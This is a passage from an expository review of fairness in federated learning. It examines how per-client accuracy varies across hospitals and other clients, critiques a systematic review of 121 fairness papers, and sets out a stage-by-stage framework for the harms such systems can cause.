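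Fed-LWR did best on both counts. Its mean score was also higher than FedAvg's, at 93.3 versus 88.8 on the prostate scans and 87.2 versus 84.6 on the eye images. As with CRAFT and FedPCD on simulated clients, much of its advantage may come from better training overall.

A conference reviewer argued that uneven performance between hospitals is just the familiar problem of differing data under a new name. In reply, Yan and colleagues reported results for FedBN, a method designed for differing data. Its mean on the prostate scans was high, at 91.6, but its standard deviation, 5.4, was larger than FedAvg's. So a method can handle differing data well on average and still leave performance more uneven across hospitals. Yan and colleagues also repeated the prostate experiment with two more random seeds and found that Fed-LWR's lead over every rival was statistically significant. They did no such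 check on the eye results, where several gains and losses are below one point.

### Weak clients gain most, and strong ones sometimes lose

The clearest positive result comes from a study of blood donors. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) used 54,446 blood samples from 25 donation centres in England to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. They trained with FedMAP, which gives each centre a personalised model. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with iron deficiency above a random person without it.

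Of the 25 centres, 24 did better with the federated model than with a model trained only on their own data. The other centre, which had the best local model, with an AUC of 0.898, did slightly worse. The mean AUC rose from 0.845 to 0.872, equal to that of a model trained on the pooled data, and the standard deviation across centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. The range between regional medians narrowed from 0.117 to 0.065.

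Centres with weaker local models gained more, with a correlation of −0.74 between local AUC and gain. Part of this correlation arises because the gain is the federated score minus the local one, so a centre whose local score was low by chance will show a large gain.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, found a similar but less certain pattern among 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. They compared federated and local versions of three kinds of model and calculated a confidence interval for the change in AUC at each hospital.

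| | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.002 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | +0.053 |
| Neural network | +0.060 |

The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At most hospitals the interval included zero, so the data do not show whether those hospitals gained or lost. The neural network had the highest average gain but also the largest single loss, 0.088, with an interval entirely below zero.

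The smallest hospital had the largest gain, 0.368, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.63. It had 86 patients and would have tested on about 17 of them. The gain comes from the random forest, in which each hospital grows a share of 550 trees in proportion to its patients, or about three trees for this one. If those three trees were also its local model, some of the gain would come from having more trees rather than from other hospitals' patients.

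Smaller studies show losses at particular sites:

- *New York, five hospitals.* *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* reports that a federated linear model for COVID-19 deaths did worse than the local one only at the hospital in Queens, by 0.012 in AUC.
- *Florida, two hospitals.* In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, the federated model predicted long stays in intensive care as well as the Gainesville hospital's own model (0.90) and slightly worse than Jacksonville's (0.87 against 0.89). Each hospital's own model did much worse at the other hospital, at 0.82 and 0.79.
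- *Taiwan, three hospital branches.* In *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, federating lowered the Taipei branch's AUC from 0.96 to 0.90. The other two branches improved, but the comparison there is with Taipei's model and not with models of their own.

The clients that lost, including the best of the English centres and the Taipei branch, tended to have strong models of their own. Queens was an exception, since it was a small hospital with 540 patients.

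An average gain can hide losses at individual clients. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, a multinational study, reports a 16% improvement in AUC averaged over the sites' own test sets, but AUC could still have fallen at some sites. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), which works mostly with simulated clients, reports that in the settings where one method beat local training on average, between 8% and 32% of clients still did worse than with local training.

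### Scores that rest on a few patients

Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues (2022) assembled FLamby, the standard collection of naturally divided health data, from seven public datasets with two to six clients each. They compared several federated methods with local training and with training on the pooled data. They found that some federated methods beat local training but fell short of pooled training on two datasets (kidney scans and skin images), and that collaborating had no benefit on three others (breast tissue slides, lung scans and brain scans). These results are averages over the clients, so they do not show which clients gained.

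The limit on rounds may have lowered the federated methods' scores. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found that FedAvg had not finished learning after FLamby's default number of rounds on either the heart-disease records or the skin images. Malkani also lists FLamby's published FedAvg scores for each centre in three of the datasets. The score for skin images is balanced accuracy, the share of each lesion type's images that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the types.

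| Source of the skin images | Training images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 9,930 | 56.0% |
| Vienna, first imaging system | 3,163 | 60.6% |
| Vienna, second imaging system | 2,691 | 64.5% |
| Queensland | 1,807 | 42.3% |
| New York | 655 | 38.7% |
| Vienna, third imaging system | 351 | 61.2% |

The smallest client has the second-highest score and the largest has only the fourth, even though FedAvg favours clients with more data. The three clients with the highest scores are all parts of one hospital in Vienna, which FLamby divides by imaging system. They probably score well because they resemble one another, so the smallest benefits from the data of the other two. Queensland and New York have no similar client to benefit from. The exact order is uncertain because the scores have standard deviations of 5 to 14 points between training runs and some centres have no images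 of the rarer lesions.

The other two datasets are too small to reveal much about individual clients. For heart disease, accuracy was 73.1% in Cleveland and 65.0% in Switzerland, but the Swiss test set has only 16 patients, so each patient changes accuracy by about 6 points. For breast cancer survival, the score is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk. Canada had the highest score, 0.867, but its test set has only three comparable pairs. Its mean and standard deviation over five runs are what would result if the model ranked all three pairs correctly in four runs and only one in the fifth.

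A measure of spread treats these scores as equally reliable. In a federation of four or six members, one such score can decide which method looks fairest.

### From test records to patients

A comparison on held-out records can show whether a shared model would have predicted a client's past cases better than the client's own model, but the result depends on how good the local model is. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues chose the model and its settings by testing on the pooled data, and used the same ones for each client alone. A hospital with 30 patients might have done better with a simpler model, in which case its measured gain from federating is too large.

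The results also depend on which clients the researchers kept. FLamby's kidney data come from 79 hospitals, but only the six with at least ten training scans became clients, and most of these have just three test scans. Yu and colleagues left out users with fewer than 150 posts. In the Brazilian study the smallest hospitals gained most, so dropping small clients may understate the benefits of federating. It also hides how badly a shared model serves them. The remaining clients are those whose records someone had already collected and agreed to share. The English blood donors had also volunteered for a trial, and may be healthier than the patients a hospital would test for iron deficiency.

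Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found real deployment in only about 5% of studies of federated learning in healthcare. The deployed systems they name include MELLODDY, a drug-discovery consortium. Zhang and colleagues installed their own platform at five institutions in four countries, but live training there still awaits approval, and the results from the 25 centres come from a simulation.

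Even a large gain in AUC may not help patients, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Suppose two hospitals send patients to intensive care when their predicted risk of death exceeds 20%, and the shared model predicts twice the true risk for everyone at one of them. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but that hospital now sends patients whose true risk is just over 10%. Detecting this requires checking the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match actual death rates. The meta-analysis *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* found an AUC of 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for models trained on pooled data, but none of the studies it included had reported calibration.

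## What a review of 121 papers found, and how far its criticism holds

Few studies of fairness in federated learning use naturally divided data. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in the field and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on domain-specific data. They concluded that researchers usually define fairness without working out who could be harmed, or how.

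### How Taik and colleagues chose and sorted the papers

The reviewers searched DBLP, a computer science publication database, for work published up to December 2024 that combined "federated learning" with "bias" or a word beginning with "fair". They included journals and conferences in networking and economics as well as machine learning. They then removed theses, slides, abstracts, duplicates, papers that used "bias" in an unrelated statistical sense, papers from predatory venues, and paywalled papers their universities could not access.

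For each remaining paper they recorded the motive and any real-world example, the definition of fairness and whom it considered, the stages of training that the method changed, and the datasets. They also sorted the papers by their notion of fairness:

| Notion of fairness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Group fairness | 34.0% |
| Performance-centred fairness | 28.0% |
| Collaborative fairness | 21.6% |
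| Participation fairness | 8.4% |
| Surveys and other | 8.0% |

Equal accuracy across clients is therefore the usual meaning of "performance fairness", but not of fairness in the field as a whole. The 28% (about 34 papers) also includes work on improving performance for the worst-served clients and on giving similar clients similar performance.

The sorting is approximate. Taik and colleagues did it by hand, acknowledge that it involved interpretation, and do not report checking whether two readers would sort the papers the same way. The notions of fairness also overlap, although the shares add up to 100%. If four papers moved from group fairness to performance-centred fairness, the two largest categories would change places. Taik and colleagues describe collaborative fairness as almost a third of the papers, but their count is 26 of 121, or just over a fifth.

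### Hospitals as the motive, benchmarks as the test

Health care was the most common motive in the performance-fairness papers, usually with the aim of narrowing gaps between hospitals. Only five of these papers used domain-specific data, most of it medical, including the prostate scans and eye photographs in the work by Yan and colleagues. Most of the others used general image collections such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made the clients differ by giving them uneven mixes of classes or rotating their pictures. Taik and colleagues object that a rare class of picture then stands in for a disadvantaged group of people.

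Five of about 34 papers is 15%, a higher share than in the rest of the sample. Among the group-fairness papers, Taik and colleagues found only one that took both its motive and its data from a real federated setting, and only one of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness used data relevant to its stated application.

The count depends on what "domain-specific" means. Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on data from real vehicle sensors and Twitter accounts. Taik and colleagues cite the paper as an example of performance fairness but do not list it among the five. They seem to count data as domain-specific only when it comes from the field that motivates the paper. If the clients only had to be real units, the share would be higher.

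The review searched DBLP, which holds titles and other publication details but not abstracts or full texts, so it found papers whose titles mention fairness or bias. Most of the studies that compared shared models with local ones, such as those on Reddit users and Brazilian hospitals, have neither word in their titles. The 10% figure therefore describes research labelled as being about fairness, and other researchers have tested federated learning on real clients without using that label.

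A second review gives a different picture of health care. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, searched several databases and kept 38 studies from 2020 to 2024. Twenty-two of them dealt with disparities between groups of patients, and 19 with evenness between institutions. Eleven dealt with several kinds of fairness, but only four considered people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

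So more than half of these studies considered patients and not only hospitals. The sample favours such work, because Mir and colleagues kept only studies that discussed ethical questions and excluded 74 for lack of clinical validation. Even so, few of the 38 reported use in real clinics.

### The five pitfalls

Taik and colleagues argue that definitions of fairness in federated learning are "often optimized for system-level performance or developer convenience", when they should promote equity for clients or end users. To support this, they identify five recurring pitfalls, not all of which apply to equal accuracy.

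Papers usually describe federated learning as an exchange between a server and its clients and leave out everyone else. When the client is a hospital, the model also affects patients, doctors and administrators, and when it is a bank, regulators and auditors have a stake too. Several papers do not specify whether their method is meant to be fair to institutions or to people. This criticism applies directly to equal accuracy, which summarises each client with a single accuracy figure and so hides any gap between the people within it.

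The mismatch between motives and data also applies directly to performance-centred fairness. Taik and colleagues add that simulated clients differ only in their data. They have the same computers, connections and reasons to take part, so the experiments leave out some inequalities that a fairness method might need to address.

The criticism holds best for the third pitfall, protecting the system, but this pitfall concerns collaborative fairness, which gives low contributors a worse model or a smaller reward. A hospital may contribute little because it is poor or because its patients are unusual, and the weaker model then serves those patients worse. Taik and colleagues say that guarding against free riders, who take the model and contribute nothing, is a security matter, not a fairness one. Objectives for equal accuracy work the other way. q-FFL gives a client with low accuracy more weight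 regardless of what it contributed, so it would tend to help the clients that Taik and colleagues worry about.

Most methods change only one or two steps of training. The performance-fairness papers most often change aggregation, the step where the server combines updates (16 papers). The group-fairness papers concentrate on local training (22 papers) and aggregation (17). Taik and colleagues find that work on performance fairness covers more of the training process than work on group fairness, so this criticism only partly applies to work on equal accuracy.

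Taik and colleagues found few papers that considered more than one notion of fairness, and those mostly studied the side effects of privacy techniques. But several notions can matter at once, and they might conflict. Suppose competing banks train a fraud detector together. Each wants a model that works well on its own transactions, and each has customers from different groups. Rewarding banks according to their contributions might penalise one that serves a minority population, and reducing bias within each bank might lower overall accuracy.

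The review's search probably missed relevant work. Cui and colleagues' method limits bias inside each client while protecting the worst-served client, and Gao and colleagues' anti-Matthew method narrows gaps in both accuracy and bias. Neither paper has "fair" or "bias" in its title. Such methods may still be rare, but they are probably more common than the review suggests.

### The abstraction error

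The first pitfall draws on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Programmers routinely treat software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argue that this does not work for fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. They use the term "abstraction error" for calling a tool fair without regard to its setting.

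The main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The software's makers might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit if the court uses the recommended thresholds. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and may depart from them more often for one group than for another. The guarantee then covers the scores but not the judges' decisions about who goes to jail.

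The same can happen in a federation. Suppose a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is equally accurate at two hospitals. If only one has enough nurses to respond at night, its patients benefit more, and no measure of the model's accuracy can show this.

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that lead to the error. Overlooking the judge is an example of the framing trap, and two others also apply to equal accuracy. The *portability trap* is carrying a solution from one social setting to another where it does not fit. Li and colleagues used one definition of fairness for vehicle sensors, Twitter accounts and characters in Shakespeare's plays. Nobody is wronged when a model predicts one character's lines worse than another's, so equal accuracy across characters is a statistical property with no moral weight.

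The *formalism trap* is the mistake of expecting a formula to capture everything fairness means, when fairness can also depend on procedure and context and can be disputed. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. Variance in accuracy measures only outcomes, not whether the clients had any say in the training objective or knew that some would lose accuracy to benefit others.

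This criticism is of a field's habits, and Selbst and colleagues write that most individual contributions are excellent on their own terms. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that no large organisation could work without abstraction, since each person or component needs a simplified view of the others. In their account, abstraction goes wrong when it leaves out context that matters.

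By that test, equal accuracy suits phones better than hospitals. A phone usually has one owner, so accuracy on that phone is a reasonable summary of how well the model serves that person. Accuracy at a hospital doesn't show which patients the errors affect. A paper about training methods can reasonably leave this out only if whoever deploys the model checks it later.

### Where harm can enter a federated system

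In place of a single metric, Taik and colleagues propose a harm-centred framework, in which developers go through a system stage by stage and ask who could be harmed at each one. Some harm starts in the data, through past injustice, missing groups of people or faulty measurements, and developers of federated systems have little control over how clients collect data. The framework therefore concentrates on the choices that developers do make:

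- *Problem formulation.* Developers decide what the model predicts and what counts as success. A single goal may not suit every client. A health model that ignores regional differences in how common a disease is, for example, may keep failing in some places.
- *Initialisation.* A large model may not run on an old phone, which shuts its owner out of training. A pretrained starting model may reflect data unlike the clients' own.
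- *Client selection.* Phones are often offline or low on battery, and a server that wants fast training drops the slow ones. Some servers favour clients with more data, although much of that data may be repetitive. Picking the same client too often also exposes its data more.
- *Aggregation.* Updates that miss the deadline usually do not count, so the model drifts towards clients with fast connections. Weighting by data size favours large clients.
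- *Evaluation.* An average can hide clients that the model serves badly. Taik and colleagues recommend also reporting who took part, who dropped out and how groups of people fared, and continuing to check after deployment.
- *Incentives.* Measures of contribution tend to favour clients whose data resemble the majority's. A client with rare data may get a low reward although the model needs that data.
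- *Privacy and security.* The noise that protects privacy lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups, and defences against attackers may mistake an unusual but honest client for a hostile one.

q-FFL and most related methods act at the aggregation stage. They can offset the advantage of large clients, but they cannot help a phone that never manages to train, and the usual measures may not even register its absence. In the earlier example, model A has accuracies of 95, 90, 85 and 50. If client 4 drops out and the server stops counting it, the mean rises from 80 to 90, the variance falls from 312.5 to 16.7, and the lowest accuracy rises from 50 to 85. None of the remaining clients is any better off.

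### Which harms appear in the spread of accuracy

Taik and colleagues distinguish five kinds of harm. *Quality-of-service* harm occurs when the model performs unequally across clients, and the variance of accuracy measures this inequality. The other four can occur even when that variance is zero.

*Allocative* harm is an unfair distribution of benefits or resources. Suppose two banks share a model for judging loan applications, and it is equally accurate at both. If its errors at the first bank are refusing people who would have repaid, and its errors at the second are approving people who default, only the first bank's customers are wrongly denied credit.

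*Representational* harm is the reinforcement of stereotypes or the marginalisation of a group. For example, a phone keyboard might suggest an insult after the name of an ethnic group. This would happen too rarely to affect the accuracy of next-word prediction, and if many people in the training data wrote that way, the suggestion would count as correct.

*Privacy* harm overlaps with uneven accuracy. In the main example from Taik and colleagues, clients with few or unusual records lose accuracy when the system adds noise, which widens the spread. Disclosure does not widen it, because a model that has memorised a patient's record can be equally accurate at every hospital. Taik and colleagues also warn that pursuing fairness can make memorisation worse, and giving extra weight to a client with very few records could plausibly do this.

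Honest clients suffer *reputational* harm when the system treats them as attackers. They may lose rewards and the trust of the other members, and the server may exclude them. If the server then leaves them out of its evaluation, the measured spread of accuracy across clients is likely to shrink.

Taik and colleagues reviewed papers and did not study deployed systems, so they can show what researchers left unexamined, but not that anyone was harmed or how often these harms occur. They cite experiments for some of the risks, such as the unequal effect of privacy noise, and describe others as possible.

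Taik and colleagues also do not apply the framework to a real system, and it gives no way to weigh one harm against another. A developer who could narrow the gap between hospitals only by increasing the risk of disclosure could use it to identify the right questions, but not to decide what to do. They want clients, domain experts and affected communities to take part in such decisions, which is easier to arrange with ten hospitals than with the users of ten million phones.

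### What Li and colleagues claimed for q-FFL

Some of the criticism targets claims that Li and colleagues, who introduced q-FFL, did not make. They defined fairness as even accuracy across devices, "as opposed to the protection of a specific attribute", and called the definition informal. They compared it with accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates for groups such as women and men. Where devices divide along such lines, they described their notion as a relaxed version of parity, because it seeks similar rather than identical accuracy. They did not claim that q-FFL protects groups of people within a client. The problem arises when later papers use the same measure for hospitals and give patients' welfare as the reason.

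The criticism that these definitions serve system-level performance applies much better to the limits and reasons that researchers attach to fairness than to the definitions themselves. If system-level performance means average accuracy, FedAvg already aims for that, and q-FFL gives some of it up to help badly served clients. But Li and colleagues, like the network operators whose rules they adapted, wanted to keep the total high, and they chose q so that the average would hardly change. A client's claim to better accuracy therefore counts only as long as meeting it barely lowers the federation's overall performance.

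In their survey, Mukhtiar and colleagues give reasons that are more openly about the system. They write that clients who feel unfairly treated may stop taking part, and that a server treating all clients alike regardless of contribution may fail to attract good ones. They add that "a fair but less-performing model is not ideal".

Such reasons often lead to the same decisions as concern for the clients, because a federation of five hospitals needs all five. The decisions can differ when the federation can do without a client. In the Reddit study, the users who would have done better alone could leave without lowering average accuracy, so an operator interested only in the quality of the shared model would have no reason to keep them. The variance at least gives a small or unprofitable client the same weight as a large one.

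The variance is indeed convenient because it is easy to compute, but on phones the alternatives may be unavailable. Taik and colleagues themselves list the server's limited access to users' traits among the basic difficulties of federated learning. Convenience is a weaker excuse for a group of hospitals that record their patients' age and sex.

### Research since the review

Taik and colleagues released their review as a preprint in May 2025 and published the final version that October. The survey by Mukhtiar and colleagues covers the same period, not the field's response to the review. One version dates from February 2026, but the survey first appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, does not cite the review, and covers no work newer than 2024.

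Mukhtiar and colleagues largely agree with the review. They put variance and standard deviation first among their measures of fairness, and only two of the 14 methods in their comparison table were tested on medical images. They name four open problems, each a trade-off between fairness and another goal (accuracy, privacy, generalisation or utility).

Both systematic reviews stop at December 2024, so evidence of later change comes from individual papers, which can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Some keep the old definition. Kharaghani and colleagues still defined fairness by variance in August 2025, and *FairGFL* (December 2025) defines fairness between clients as consistent performance, measured for instance by variance or entropy.

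Other papers mix realistic and artificial clients. *When the Server Steps In* (2026), a paper on group fairness, uses four sets of US census data divided among the 50 states and Puerto Rico. It also uses handwritten digits with a single digit per client and CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. The criticism of simulated clients therefore applies to its image tests but not to its census tests.

*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) compares clients by how much they benefit relative to their opportunities to take part, so that a phone does not fall behind merely because it is often offline. This accounts for some of the inequality in client selection that the spread of accuracy does not capture. According to its impact statement, the work should have no significant negative consequences beyond those of federated learning in general,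 but the statement does not discuss who might lose from the change.

In the abstract of *Fair Federated Learning*, a talk at the Netys conference in June 2026, the speaker also argues that definitions of fairness often put system performance ahead of protecting the most vulnerable. The wording is so close to the review's that the talk may well come from the same researchers, in which case it is not independent support.

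*Federated Agent Optimization* (October 2026) applies similar concerns to federations of AI agents, which share skills and memories as well as model parameters. It notes that a federation can improve overall while results differ widely between clients. It calls for a definition of fairness that includes what each participant contributes, what it receives, and the privacy it loses and the computing and communication it must provide. It also argues that clients should be able to reject a shared capability whose local value does not justify its burden or risk. A hospital with that right could keep its own model whenever the shared one served its patients worse, even if the shared model were equally accurate across the federation.
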